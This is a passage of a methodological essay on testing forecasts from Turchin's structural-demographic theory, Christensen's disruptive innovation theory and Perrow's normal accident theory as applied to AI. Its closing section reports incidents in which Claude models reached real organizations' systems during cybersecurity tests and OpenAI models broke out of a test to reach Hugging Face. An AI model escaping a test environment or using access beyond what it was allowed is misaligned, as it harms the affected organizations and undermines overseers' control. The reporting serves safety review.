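A simple 50-year cycle would have given the same forecast for the United States, where political violence peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970. Turchin and Korotayev say that the 2010 forecast left this cycle out. But the Lexington Institute's summary reports that Turchin told *Nature*'s readers of a 50-year cycle with another spike due, and DeFranco (2020) lists the cycle as one of two grounds for the forecast. The American result can't distinguish the index from the cycle. Britain's can to some extent, because fifty years from its last peak would be the early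 2030s, and unrest rose there well before that. The early rise favors either the index or a shared shock over a fixed cycle. Turchin (2012) had also failed to find the cycle in Chinese data.

### Critics and replies

In *Book Review* (2019), a Slate Star Codex post on Turchin's *Ages of Discord*, Scott Alexander wondered whether Turchin had picked the data series that fit his theory. Alexander tried some others, including the exchange rate between the dollar and the pound. Turchin replied in *Why Theory Is Important* that the theory determines which variables matter, and that exchange rates are not among them. He also described the United States as an out-of-sample case, because he and Sergey Nefedov had already listed the theory's predictions in a 2009 book on agrarian societies.

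The reply is fair about exchange rates, but researchers still have a good deal of freedom in choosing and interpreting proxies. Turchin writes in *The Structural-Demographic State of America* (2025) that he used about 40 proxies for the theory's variables in *Ages of Discord*, and another researcher could have chosen a different 40. He also writes that growing social pressure could show up as more homicides, but American homicides fell in the 1990s while the pressure grew. He suggests that a fourfold rise in imprisonment may explain this, and adds that homicide is not a fundamental driver in the theory. He could be right on both points. Still, a rise in homicides would have looked like support for the theory, and the fall was not counted against it, which is the asymmetry Meehl complained about.

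Turchin and Korotayev's historical evidence has a similar weakness. They list about twenty cases, from the late Roman Republic to the Arab Spring in Egypt, and report that the data support the theory well. Nearly all are crises, so the list can't show how often high pressure doesn't lead to one. A 2025 study, whose abstract is on Turchin's *Search Publications* page, covers four societies that averted a crisis through reform, among them England and Russia in the mid-19th century. Reform may have saved them, but unless researchers define in advance how much reform is sufficient, they can credit reform whenever high pressure doesn't end in a crisis, and the theory will fit any outcome.

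In October 2026, an editorial in the French magazine *Le Point* used the theory to explain violence in Paris that had already happened, citing poorer workers, rivalry within the elite and a weaker state. Turchin's *Work on Political Instability* page lists the editorial and a *Le Monde* article on sociologists' objections to the idea of elite overproduction. According to its headline, the idea misses the anger of the young. Turchin used the *Le Monde* article to clarify his views on inequality and to oppose restricting access to universities.

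ACOUP's *Fireside Friday* (2021), a post on a history blog, describes it as "a bit bizarre" that Turchin calls prediction overrated when he so readily makes predictions to journalists. Turchin's answer, in several places, is that scientists, unlike prophets, make predictions to test theories rather than to know the future. On that view, a forecast must be capable of turning out wrong. Turchin published such a forecast in 2017.

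### The 2017 forecast

In the January 2017 post, Turchin predicted that political violence in the United States would exceed two thresholds by 2025: 100 fatal events in five years, and 5 deaths per million people over the same span. If violence did not exceed these thresholds, he wrote, "then SDT [structural-demographic theory] is wrong". The one exception he allowed was if politicians took his advice and introduced reforms.

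In *Revisiting a 2017 Prediction*, Turchin (2026) reports that the latest five-year count of events has just exceeded 100 and calls the forecast fulfilled. He does not mention the threshold for deaths. The event list behind his claim, Seshat's *US Political Violence Database*, contains 91 events and 325 deaths for 2021 to 2024, and entries up to July 2025 add 6 events and 24 deaths. The total of 349 deaths is about 1 per million people, whereas the threshold required roughly 1,700 deaths. The forecast therefore narrowly met Turchin's threshold for events but missed his threshold for deaths by a factor of five.

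Turchin had warned in 2017 that the death rate was the less stable measure. Deaths from political violence follow a fat-tailed distribution, in which a few very large events account for much of the total, so the rate can rise or fall sharply depending on whether a single bombing occurs. He also noted that medicine now saves more gunshot victims than it did a century ago. These are reasonable grounds for preferring the event count, but he already knew them when he chose both thresholds.

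The event count also has problems. Of the 100 most recent entries in the database, 86 are classed as "terrorism" and 5 as "riot". The compilers define terrorism broadly enough to include attacks by one person on a school or workplace, such as the 2022 shooting in Uvalde, Texas, in which 22 people died. Turchin acknowledges that individuals now instigate most of the violence and describes this as a new observation. That pattern doesn't obviously follow from a theory about conflict between the population, the elite and the state.

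Much of the rise may also have come before the forecast. In a comment under the 2017 post, a reader used a separate database of mass shootings to estimate that rampage attacks alone already numbered about 70 per five years. A forecaster who knew this but had no theory would have expected a total not far below 100. The margin is so narrow that small errors in the list matter. One racist attack in Jacksonville, Florida, in August 2023 seems to appear twice, but the compilers also ask readers to suggest missing events, so a complete list could be longer. A different monitoring project, described by Princeton SPIA (2026), found political violence rising again after fluctuating since its highs in 2020 and 2021. This fits Turchin's general picture of a long unstable period but doesn't show whether the country crossed his thresholds.

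### Japan and other forecasts still open

Some of Turchin's recent forecasts are less exact. Fortune (2024) reports his view that Western countries are in much more danger than Russia of a major outbreak of violence. This forecast has no date or measure, so it is hard to say what would count against it.

Orlandi and Turchin's (2025) study, *A Structural-Demographic Analysis of Japan*, is more promising. They calculate a stress index from the 1990s to the present and project it to 2050 under several scenarios, with and without government intervention. They plan to check the projections after ten years, in about 2035. They also plan to compare the theory's drivers of unrest with those proposed by other theories, a comparison missing from the 2010 forecast. The abstract doesn't state what level of unrest would lead them to consider the theory wrong.

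Using several scenarios is a sensible way to allow for decisions that nobody can foresee, but it also makes it easier to find a match afterward. The assessors should therefore identify which scenario occurred from wages, elite numbers and public debt alone, before they look at unrest. The result would count against the theory if the index climbed but unrest rose no more than Japan's past record would suggest, or if unrest surged while the index fell. It would count less strongly against the theory if a trend line or a rival set of drivers forecast unrest better.

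Turchin's group is also preparing forecasts for twelve more countries. These could provide the comparison that was missing in western Europe, as long as the indices differ enough between countries. If the theory is right, unrest should grow most where the index rises most. If unrest grows by similar amounts everywhere, a common cause is the better explanation, even if all twelve forecasts of "growing instability" come true.

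Turchin has already set up such a test on a different subject, the war in Ukraine. In November 2023 he pre-registered two hypotheses. If economic power decides wars of attrition, Ukraine should win, and if casualty rates decide them, Russia should. He added a third possibility, that unforeseen events would determine the outcome, and specified the data he would use to judge among the three after the war.

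## Disruptive innovation: a theory of why leading firms fail

The theory of disruptive innovation is about companies, so it needs less adapting to apply to an AI developer than a theory of civil war or revolution does. Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, set it out in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) to explain why well-managed firms lose markets they once led. Konno (2026) reports that many executives built the idea into their strategies because they feared the dilemma, and that researchers have used it in fields as different as healthcare and tourism management. Christensen also made several public forecasts, and critics have checked his examples one by one.

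### How a leading firm loses its market

In Christensen's account, managers cause the failure by doing what good managers normally do. Christensen, McDonald and colleagues (2018), in *Disruptive Innovation*, describe roughly this sequence:

1. The leading firms, or incumbents, improve their products for their best customers, who bring in the highest margins. Christensen calls these improvements sustaining innovations.
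2. The products improve faster than customers' needs grow, so many customers end up with more performance than they can use. This is called overshoot.
3. An entrant offers something worse by the usual measures but cheaper, smaller or more convenient. It sells to the least demanding customers (a low-end disruption) or to people who were not buying at all (a new-market disruption).
4. The incumbents could make a similar product, but the market looks small, the margins are low and their best customers don't want it.
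5. The entrant's product improves until mainstream customers accept it. The incumbents retreat to more expensive tiers of the market, and the entrant follows them.

Small steel mills that started with cheap products are a standard example of low-end disruption. Sony's transistor radio, whose first buyers were teenagers, is an example of new-market disruption.

The fourth step separates the theory from older ones. Earlier scholars argued that firms fail when their skills become obsolete, whereas Christensen argued that they fail even though they have the skills to survive.

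### The disk-drive evidence and Lepore's objections

Christensen developed the theory from the history of hard disk drives. Michael Raynor, his co-author on the 2003 sequel *The Innovator's Solution*, describes the data in Deloitte's *Of waves and ripples*. The data cover every disk drive introduced worldwide between 1977 and 1989. Incumbents tended to lead when a new drive offered more capacity or recording density. But when a drive was smaller, lighter and more rugged yet no better by the usual measures, entrants led and incumbents languished or failed. The pattern held over several generations of drives.

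Christensen's data cover the whole disk drive industry, so he could not have picked only the firms that suited him. But the theory may be overfitted to disk drives, an unusual industry that he said had seen more pervasive, rapid and unrelenting change than any other in the history of business.

The historian Jill Lepore re-examined the theory's original cases in the *New Yorker* in 2014. As Slate (2014) summarizes her essay, Seagate, the disk-drive maker Christensen treated as a prime example of a disrupted firm, was still an industry leader, while many of the entrants had failed. In steel, Lepore thought labor problems had hurt U.S. Steel more than the small mills had, and the company was still the largest domestic producer.

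Lepore also objected to how Christensen defined success. He counted a disk-drive firm as successful if its revenue reached $50 million, in 1987 dollars, in any one year of the study. A firm that passed that mark in 1985 and went bankrupt in 1987 would count as a success. Raynor replies that any definition of business success is arbitrary, and that Lepore didn't show that a different threshold would change the result. He is right that settling this would require redoing the analysis. But even a perfect measure of entrants' success would not show that incumbents failed, since both can grow in an expanding market.

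The steel case illustrates the problem, because U.S. Steel survived 46 years of competition from Nucor, the leading operator of small mills. Raynor reports that U.S. Steel had revenue of $4.4 billion in 1966, against $21 million for Nucor. By 2012 the two were almost equal, at $19.3 billion and $19.4 billion. Raynor adds that Nucor was also much more profitable for its size.

Raynor replies that disruption need not bankrupt anyone and that the theory is about how entrants succeed. But in 2003 he and Christensen wrote that disruptors are on a path that will "ultimately crush the incumbents". The later version is a different prediction, which is easier to defend but less useful for predicting whether a leading firm will fail.

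Slate's writer also points out that Lepore cherry-picked her counterexamples, just as Christensen had done with his examples. More hand-picked cases from either side would not have settled much.

### Did the theory's own examples fit?

Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tried a more systematic check in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015). They took all 77 cases that *The Innovator's Dilemma* and *The Innovator's Solution* present as examples, and surveyed and interviewed at least one expert on each. *Debating Disruptive Innovation* (MIT Sloan Management Review) puts the number of experts at 79, while King's *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation* (2017) puts it at 82. More than half were academics, and the rest were writers of book-length histories, financial analysts and people who had worked in the industries.

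The interviewers mentioned disruptive innovation only at the end. They first asked whether firms had been improving their products, whether the improvement exceeded what most customers could absorb, whether firms could have profitably made a simpler, cheaper product, and whether the leading firms floundered as a result of the innovation. "Floundered" could mean losing significant market share. If experts on the same case disagreed, King and Baatartogtokh counted the answer that favored the theory.

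| Element of the theory | Cases that met it (of 77) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbents were improving their products | 53 | 69% |
| The improvements overshot customers' needs | 17 | 22% |
| Incumbents were able to respond | 47 | 61% |
| Incumbents floundered | 48 | 62% |
| All four | 7 | 9% |

The seven cases that fitted the theory include Amazon, Salesforce and the accounting program QuickBooks. Among the others, one physician questioned whether surgery could have overshot patients' needs before endoscopy arrived, asking if that would mean "too little risk of death". Local butchers had not been innovating before the big meatpackers replaced them, and post offices lacked the skills and the freedom to compete with email providers.

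The low overall share is mostly due to overshoot, which limited the number of cases that could have met all four elements to 17. A defender of the theory could fairly object to the wording of the question about overshoot, because the theory needs only some customers at the bottom of the market to have more than they can use. That may be true even if most customers do not. Overshoot also seems less important when an entrant sells to people who were not buying anything. There were about as many experts as cases, so many cases probably had only one expert judging them. King and Baatartogtokh accept that some experts may be wrong, but argue that several random errors would not change the main findings.

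Even setting aside the overshoot question, the results are poor for examples that the theory's own authors chose. Incumbents did not flounder in 29 of the 77 cases.

The study cannot show how often the theory's forecasts come true, because its cases were not a fair sample of industries. Measuring that would require a list of markets in which the first three elements were present, regardless of what happened next, and a comparable list in which they were absent. If leading firms floundered much more often in the first group, the theory would have predictive value even if most of its published examples were bad. Turchin's list of historical crises has the same gap.

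Choosing cases because they fit also hides rival explanations. King and Baatartogtokh suggest that in at least 30 percent of the cases, new opportunities attracted so many entrants that one of them was likely to win just because there were so many. Suppose 10 incumbents and 190 entrants try different ways of selling books online, and each has the same chance of finding the best one. An entrant will win 95 percent of the time even if every incumbent responds perfectly. An entrant's victory is then almost no evidence that incumbents failed to see the threat.

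### Forecasts made in advance

One of Christensen's first public forecasts failed, even though it was about the industry he knew best. In 1995 he and Joseph Bower suggested that disk-drive companies that stayed with the 2.5-inch format would lose out to new makers of 1.8-inch drives. Gary Marks, an executive at the drive maker Conner Peripherals, disagreed in print, and they replied that he was making exactly the mistake they had warned about. By 2015, according to King and Baatartogtokh, 2.5-inch and 3.5-inch drives dominated the industry and nobody made 1.8-inch drives any more. A 2003 forecast that ultrasound would disrupt X-ray and other radiation imaging also failed.

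The theory's best-known failed prediction concerns the iPhone. In a June 2007 interview quoted in *Interview with Clayton Christensen* (Schnell, 2007), Christensen called it a sustaining technology relative to Nokia's phones. According to the theory, an entrant that offers a better product to the incumbents' best customers usually loses, because the incumbents have every reason to fight back. *Clayton Christensen's Innovator's Dilemma says iPhone will fail* (Jeremy, 2007) recorded the forecast on June 28, before the phone succeeded. *Lepore challenges 'The Innovator's Dilemma,' Christensen responds*, in Electronic Design, quotes Lepore as saying that the iPhone earned $150 billion in its first five years.

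A single success for a sustaining entrant doesn't refute a theory that predicts only that such successes are unlikely. *Apple and the crisis of disruption* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2014) lists two more failed forecasts about Apple, from 2006 and 2012, but listing only failures is as selective as listing only successes. In the same 2007 interview, Christensen correctly said Google had "a pretty good run ahead of them", although anyone extending the trend would have predicted the same.

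The Disruptive Growth Fund's losses are weaker evidence against the theory than critics suggest. Swedroe writes that Christensen opened the fund with a brokerage owner and chose stocks using the theory, and that it lost 64 percent and closed within a year. Raynor writes that it closed in 2002, and that Christensen denies having launched or managed it. Both accounts say the fund started in early 2000, around the beginning of the dot-com crash, so a fair test would compare its losses with those of other technology funds. The test would also include the Disruptive Innovation Fund, which Poets&Quants' *HBS Star Prof In Court Over Investment Dispute* (2017) dates to 2007 and links to an investment firm that Christensen co-founded.

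Defenders can cite a better record. In 2004, Christensen and two co-authors published forecasts for six industries, and Christensen and colleagues later judged four of them consistent with what happened. This is encouraging, but Christensen was helping to score his own forecasts, and tossing a coin for each industry would get at least four right about a third of the time.

Raynor's tests at the chipmaker Intel are more careful. Researchers who did not know the outcomes classified 48 new ventures from their business plans. They predicted that a sustaining venture would survive if Intel already led the market, and that a disruptive one would survive if Intel had set up an autonomous unit for it. Their predictions were better than chance by a statistically significant margin. In a second study, business students at three universities predicted outcomes more accurately after a basic lesson in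 the theory.

But only about 10 percent of the ventures survived, so a forecaster who answered "failure" every time would have been right about 90 percent of the time. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the student sample was small and that survival is a crude substitute for market leadership. King suggests a simpler explanation for the Intel results, that firms do better at extending what they already do. Most theories of business would also predict this.

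### Boundaries redrawn after a miss

In 2014 Christensen reinterpreted the iPhone, the theory's most famous case. He said he had originally compared it with Nokia's phones, but it was really a disruptive product competing with the laptop. The theory allows this, because since at least 2003 it has held that an innovation can be disruptive to one firm and sustaining to another. The internet, for example, helped catalog retailers but threatened shops. But almost any successful product is a cheaper and simpler substitute for something, so a theorist who picks the comparison afterward can nearly always classify the product as disruptive to some incumbent. Raynor, another of the theory's main authors, still classed the iPhone that year as a sustaining product that had succeeded.

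Christensen, Raynor and Rory McDonald made a broader defense in the *Harvard Business Review* in December 2015. As ACS's *Uber actually fails disruption theory* reports, they argued that people use the term for any upheaval in which successful firms stumble, which is "much too broad a usage". They concluded that Uber was not disruptive in the theory's narrower sense, though Digitopoly's *Is Uber disruptive?* (2015) points out that any cab driver would call it disruptive.

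Their complaint about misuse is largely justified. Christensen and colleagues found the theory's terminology in 66,773 general-interest articles from 1993 to 2016, but in only 133 academic articles on management, and theorists aren't responsible for how other people use their terms. That defense doesn't apply to the 77 cases, though, because Christensen and Raynor selected those themselves.

A narrower definition may make a theory more precise or merely exclude its failures, depending partly on which facts the definition uses. An observer can check whether "the entrant started with customers whom the incumbents ignored" before anyone knows who will win. The verdict on Uber is acceptable in this respect because it depends on who the first riders were, not on what happened to taxi firms. A definition that included the outcome, such as "the entrant displaced the leaders", would make the theory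 true by definition.

The new boundary on the theory's scope must also apply to its successes. In an invented example, 12 of a theory's 20 forecasts are correct, or 60 percent. A defender reviews only the 8 misses and decides that 6 were outside the theory's scope, which raises the score to 12 out of 14, or 86 percent. If the defender applied the same rule to all 20 forecasts, and the rule were unrelated to accuracy, it would exclude hits and misses at about the same rate, and the score would stay near 60 percent.

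Raynor's reply to Lepore comes close to this one-sided review. Lepore had cited a construction company's failed move into building train cars and Time Inc.'s failed website, Pathfinder. Raynor classifies both as sustaining, so the theory would predict their failure. One of his reasons is that the construction company did not target unattractive customers or rely on an improving technology. Those are proper criteria, but he accepts the discount store Kmart as a disruptor without naming the technology that let it move upmarket.

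Some revisions have improved the theory's account of the evidence. When a few incumbents survived disruption, researchers noticed that these firms had set up autonomous units to pursue the new business, and this became part of the theory. The revision also gave managers advice that could prove wrong. King reports that Christensen worked with Kodak on its response to digital photography and praised how the company carried it out. Kodak became the largest seller of digital cameras in North America for a time, with 28 percent of the market, but later went bankrupt. Its rival Fujifilm prospered mainly by using its knowledge of chemicals in other products. Kodak's early success supports the claim that an incumbent can lead in a disruptive technology, but its bankruptcy counts against advising incumbents to pursue one.

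Raynor leaves open whether the theory should expand to cover Apple's successes or narrow to exclude them. Either revision would fit the iPhone, so only later products can show which is better. His Intel study suggests a test in which people who do not know how the entrants fared classify many of them from documents written at launch, using each version of the definition. If a revision is an improvement, people using it will agree on how to classify each entrant, and the entrants they label disruptive will overtake incumbents more often than other entrants in the same markets.

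## Normal accident theory: from reactors to refineries to AI

Normal accident theory holds that some technologies will eventually have serious accidents however carefully people run them. The sociologist Charles Perrow set it out in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after advising the presidential commission on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. He attributed accidents to the way a technology's parts fit together, rather than to the kind of sensible management decisions that Christensen used to explain the failure of leading firms. Several writers have applied his theory to AI, although most of the evidence for it comes from reactors, refineries and nuclear weapons.

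### Three Mile Island and Perrow's two dimensions

On March 28, 1979, the main pumps that sent water to the steam generators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant stopped. Backup pumps started, but someone had left their valves closed after earlier maintenance, so no water got through. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened to release it but then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, and the operators took this to mean it had closed. They concluded from another instrument that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and about half of the reactor's core melted.

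Engineers had planned for faults like these one at a time but not in combination, and the operators could not make sense of the combination quickly enough. Perrow concluded that the accident came from two properties of the plant, interactive complexity and tight coupling, and that other systems with both properties would have accidents too.

Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not intend and operators cannot easily see. In *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, Sammarco (2005) contrasts a row of dominoes, which topple in a predictable order when one is pushed, with a car windshield, which cracks in an unpredictable pattern when a stone hits it.

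Tight coupling means that a system's parts have little or no slack between them, so a fault spreads before anyone has time to work out what is wrong. Operators can't delay when a reactor is losing its cooling water, for example. *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) gives universities as Perrow's example of loose coupling, because a university can find a replacement if a professor can't teach.

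Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, list examples from Perrow's chart of the two properties:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear power, chemical plants, space missions |
| Loose coupling | Most manufacturing | Universities, military expeditions |

Perrow defines an accident as substantial damage to a system that disrupts its output. In a passage quoted in OODA Loop's *AI Accidents Framework from the Georgetown University CSET* (2021), he classes damage to a single part or unit as only an incident. He distinguishes component failure accidents from system accidents. In a component failure accident, one or more parts fail and the consequences follow in a sequence designers could foresee, as when a cable snaps and a crane drops its load. In a system accident, several failures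 interact in a way nobody foresaw. According to the theory, system accidents are inevitable where interactions are complex and coupling is tight.

"Normal" in this theory means built into the system, and Perrow thought system accidents were rare, which makes it hard to test the claim that they are inevitable. Even a tiny yearly risk, if it stays constant, makes an accident almost certain if the system runs long enough. An annual chance of 1 percent gives a 63 percent probability of an accident within a century, while an annual chance of 0.01 percent gives a probability of only 1 percent. Both accidents are inevitable in the long run, and an accident-free record of any length is compatible with the theory. Williams and Yampolskiy quote Shrivastava and colleagues as saying that "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes", since a system may go out of service long before it has an accident.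 To test the theory usefully, researchers therefore have to check whether complex, tightly coupled systems fail more often than others, or whether they fail in the particular ways that Perrow described.

### High reliability theory and the nuclear weapons record

In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organizations that ran hazardous technology with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Their work became the basis of high reliability theory, which attributes these low accident rates to leaders who put safety first, backups for people and equipment, constant training, and a culture of vigilance.

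The theories disagree most directly about control. Perrow argued that tight coupling requires central command, because there is no time for debate, while complexity requires people on the spot to use their own judgment. He concluded that no organization can fully provide both. High reliability theorists reply that an organization can, if everyone in it has absorbed the same goals and habits before an emergency.

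The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). By then the United States had kept nuclear weapons for 48 years without an accidental war or an accidental nuclear explosion. This record fits high reliability theory, but there would have been a 62 percent chance of it even with an accident rate of 1 percent a year. Sagan therefore worked out what each theory predicted about the inner workings of the organizations that handled the weapons, instead of relying on the outcome.

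| Subject | High reliability theory expects | Normal accident theory expects |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities | Leaders put safety first | Safety competes with other goals, such as readiness for war |
| Backups | Redundancy makes the whole safer than its parts | Redundancy adds complexity, hides faults and encourages risk-taking |
| Culture | Training prepares people to respond correctly | Training cannot cover interactions that nobody has foreseen |
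| Learning | The organization learns from its errors | Blame, secrecy and poor reports limit learning |

Sagan then searched declassified records and interviewed people who had served, and found many more close calls than the public had known about. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing a fence and set off a sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin, where pilots headed for the runway in fighters armed with nuclear weapons before an officer stopped them. In November 1979, data from a training exercise appeared on live warning screens as a large Soviet attack. Sagan concluded that normal accident theory explained the record better.

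But close calls are ambiguous evidence. A high reliability theorist can point out that the officer in Wisconsin did stop the planes. Any organization of that size would have some close calls over several decades, and neither theory predicted a number that Sagan could compare with his count.

Sagan's best evidence concerns backups, because the theories disagree about whether backups make accidents less or more likely. The Air Force kept a bomber circling near a radar station at Thule, in Greenland, to report whether the station had survived if contact was lost. In January 1968 the bomber crashed a few miles from the station with four hydrogen bombs on board. Sagan argued that a crash or an explosion at the station itself could have looked like the start of a Soviet attack, so a safety measure had created a new way for a war to start. High reliability theory did not lead anyone to expect this.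 But the patrol also reduced a risk, since its crew could confirm during a communications failure that the station was intact. The episode doesn't show which effect was larger.

La Porte replied in "A Strawman Speaks Up" (1994) that his group had described how a few organizations achieved good safety records and had never claimed that the same practices would guarantee safety elsewhere. If so, Sagan tested a stronger theory than the group held. But the weaker theory is less useful for predicting whether a new organization will be safe.

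Sagan's study is still a better test than most in this field. He derived opposing expectations from two rival theories and checked them against records that had played little part in building either. Its main weakness is that Sagan both set the expectations and judged the results, without a written rule for how many close calls would count as too many.

Later attempts to reconcile the theories have made them harder to test. As Williams and Yampolskiy summarize it, Shrivastava and colleagues assign the theories to different stages of an organization's life. High reliability theory describes the years when procedures work. Practice then drifts away from the written rules, until an unusual event requires close coordination that people can no longer manage, and a normal accident follows. This is plausible, but a defender of high reliability theory can now say that any organization that has an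 accident had already stopped being reliable. That claim can be tested only if somebody measures reliability before the accident.

A single accident can also fit many theories. In a 2010 review, the Norwegian research institute SINTEF analyzes a 2004 gas blowout under an offshore oil platform from six theoretical perspectives, including both of these. The review has a practical purpose, and an engineer may well learn something from each perspective, but an accident that six theories can explain is very weak evidence for any one of them.

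### Attempts to measure complexity and coupling

In 1999 the sociologist Andrew Hopkins criticized the theory for "ill-defined concepts" and "the absence of criteria for measuring complexity and coupling" (quoted in Sammarco). Without such criteria, the theory can become circular. Investigators often learn only from an accident that parts of a system could interact in unexpected ways. If they then call the system complex, the theory is bound to fit the accident.

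Hopkins later argued that Three Mile Island, the accident that inspired the theory, was not a normal accident either. The same kind of valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio in 1977, and operators there had also been slow to recognize it, but the warning never reached the staff in Pennsylvania. Hopkins attributed the accident to this failure to pass on information, which he thought better management could have prevented.

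Perrow conceded that he placed technologies on his chart by his own judgment. A defender can answer that judgment is good enough for rough comparisons, since nearly everyone would rate a reactor as more complex than an assembly line. Developing measures to replace his judgment would be a better defense, and a few researchers have tried to do this.

Frederick Wolf tested normal accident theory on oil refineries. In *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001), he noted that researchers had tested the theory very few times since 1984. Wolf's index, as Sammarco describes it, treats a refinery as a set of process units, pipes and connection points, and counts these to estimate how many states the plant could be in. Refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more accidental releases of hazardous material, and more fires and explosions.

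This result supports the theory, but it also has a simpler explanation. Every additional pipe is another thing that can leak, so plants with more parts should have more releases even if no two failures ever interact. The size of the increase could help distinguish the explanations. If parts fail independently, a refinery with 200 parts should have about twice as many releases as one with 100. If releases come from interactions between pairs of parts, the larger refinery should have about four times as many, because the number of possible pairs rises from 4,950 to 19,900. Comparing an index with a count of releases cannot distinguish the explanations unless the analysis also accounts for plant size.

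Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, examined 70 US refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found a statistically significant relationship (p = .01) between a refinery's available resources and its accidental releases. He suggests that tight coupling can result from tight budgets as well as from the manufacturing process. This extends Perrow's idea to something managers can change more easily than a refinery's design. But a refinery that is short of money may also repair its pipes less often, which would cause more leaks regardless of coupling. The p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation, but as with the civil war models, it doesn't show how well anyone could have forecast which refineries would have releases.

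The study's choice of outcome is also a problem. It counts releases large enough that US law requires a report, and many of these come from a single failed part. Perrow would class such an event as an incident. The substitution is understandable, since system accidents are too rare to count at 70 refineries over five years, but the result provides little evidence about the accidents the theory was meant to explain.

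Sammarco, at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, worked on computer systems used in mining. He drew a system's requirements as a network of variables, with arrows to show which depend on which, and proposed 15 measures of its complexity. One of them counts independent paths through the network:

V = e − n + 2

where e is the number of arrows and n the number of variables. Four variables in a row, joined by three arrows, have a single path. Four more arrows raise V to 5.

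To check the measures, Sammarco asked 32 people to operate simpler and more complex versions of a simulated lighting control system. They rated the complex version as less predictable, harder to observe and harder to use, and five of the 15 measures correlated with their ratings. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because if all 15 measures were useless, a 5 percent error rate would produce fewer than one such correlation on average. However, the three properties he measured all concern complexity, not coupling, and the experiment involved no accidents. It shows only the first step in Perrow's argument, that complex systems confuse people.

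Hopkins's objection is therefore weaker than it was in 1999, but only within particular industries. Wolf's index applies to refineries, and Sammarco's measures apply to software requirements. Neither can place a refinery and an AI system on the same scale, and writers on AI have gone back to relying on judgment rather than measurement.

### Where three papers place AI

Perrow's chart includes neither AI nor software, as Reason notes in an article that puts AI next to nuclear power plants, space missions and DNA sequencing. Three academic papers reach different conclusions about where AI belongs on the chart.

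In *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, Maas (2018) argues that AI is already both complex and tightly coupled. Many AI programs are opaque even to their designers, and those connected to fast networks, such as trading systems, act before people can intervene. He thinks many AI applications may be more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation. Five years later, Bianchi and colleagues classified current AI as complex but loosely coupled, because few systems pass the output of one model directly to another. They expected future AI to be tightly coupled as well.

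Maas used "coupling" to mean how quickly a program's output affects the world around it, while Bianchi and colleagues mainly used it to mean the links between one model and another. Both meanings are reasonable, but the change from 2018 to 2023 was in how the term was used, and AI itself did not become more loosely coupled. Bianchi and colleagues also do not keep to one meaning, since they describe a voice assistant's connection to credit cards as tight coupling.

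Williams and Yampolskiy grade each application on its own, which is more precise than a single verdict. They accept, though, that complexity is "ultimately subjective", because a process that baffles a beginner may seem simple to an experienced operator. Their grades are also coarse. In their table, a robot vacuum cleaner's movement has the same medium risk of a system accident as railways and universities. They grade the potential damage separately.

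| Paper | Complexity of AI | Coupling of AI | What it expects | Date or rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maas | High | Already tight in many uses | Large cascading errors | None |
| Williams and Yampolskiy | Varies by system | Varies by system | A risk grade and a damage limit for each system | None |
| Bianchi and colleagues | High | Loose now, tight later | A normal accident at some point | None |

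None of the three could easily be proved wrong. Maas calls large errors inevitable, and Bianchi and colleagues write that a normal accident is "only a matter of time", which is also true of a system with a 0.01 percent chance of an accident each year. But all three aim to give practical advice, such as adding a confirmation step before an AI system acts. That advice may be sound even if nobody can predict when the next accident will happen.

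The damage estimates of Williams and Yampolskiy come closest to a testable forecast. They estimated that a robot vacuum cleaner's movement could do at most about $200 of damage, even if an attacker controlled it. Before they finished the paper, a similar robot became tangled in the hair of someone asleep on the floor, who needed help from paramedics. They report in a footnote that this was more harm than they had thought possible. One wrong estimate about a household appliance is weak evidence against the framework, but the error could be identified only because they had given a number.

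Maas also expects fewer normal accidents where people act slowly on a program's output, as courts do with software that advises on sentencing, than in competitive settings such as cyberspace and the battlefield. A researcher could test this by counting accidents per thousand hours of use in each setting. If the rate were just as high in the slow settings, the claim would be wrong.

Bianchi and colleagues call Perrow's book "eerily prescient" because the Chernobyl disaster came two years after it was published. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) lists Chernobyl among the disasters that support a different theory. Kroll, Smart and colleagues argue that people knew of the hazards but did not act on them, for social, political and economic reasons, and they call it a misconception that such disasters result from unforeseeable interactions. They expect the same of AI, and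 point to permanent rush work and cultures that discourage bad news. The theories disagree about whether anyone knew of the specific hazard beforehand, which investigators can often establish.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were supposed to run in a closed simulation. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misunderstanding between the company and its testing partner, Irregular, left an internet connection open. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, and neither company knew the connection was open.

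Anthropic began looking for such cases on July 23, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. The two affected organizations that it had reached by July 30 had not noticed anything. In August, Anthropic discovered that its search had missed some records, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other incidents of similar severity.

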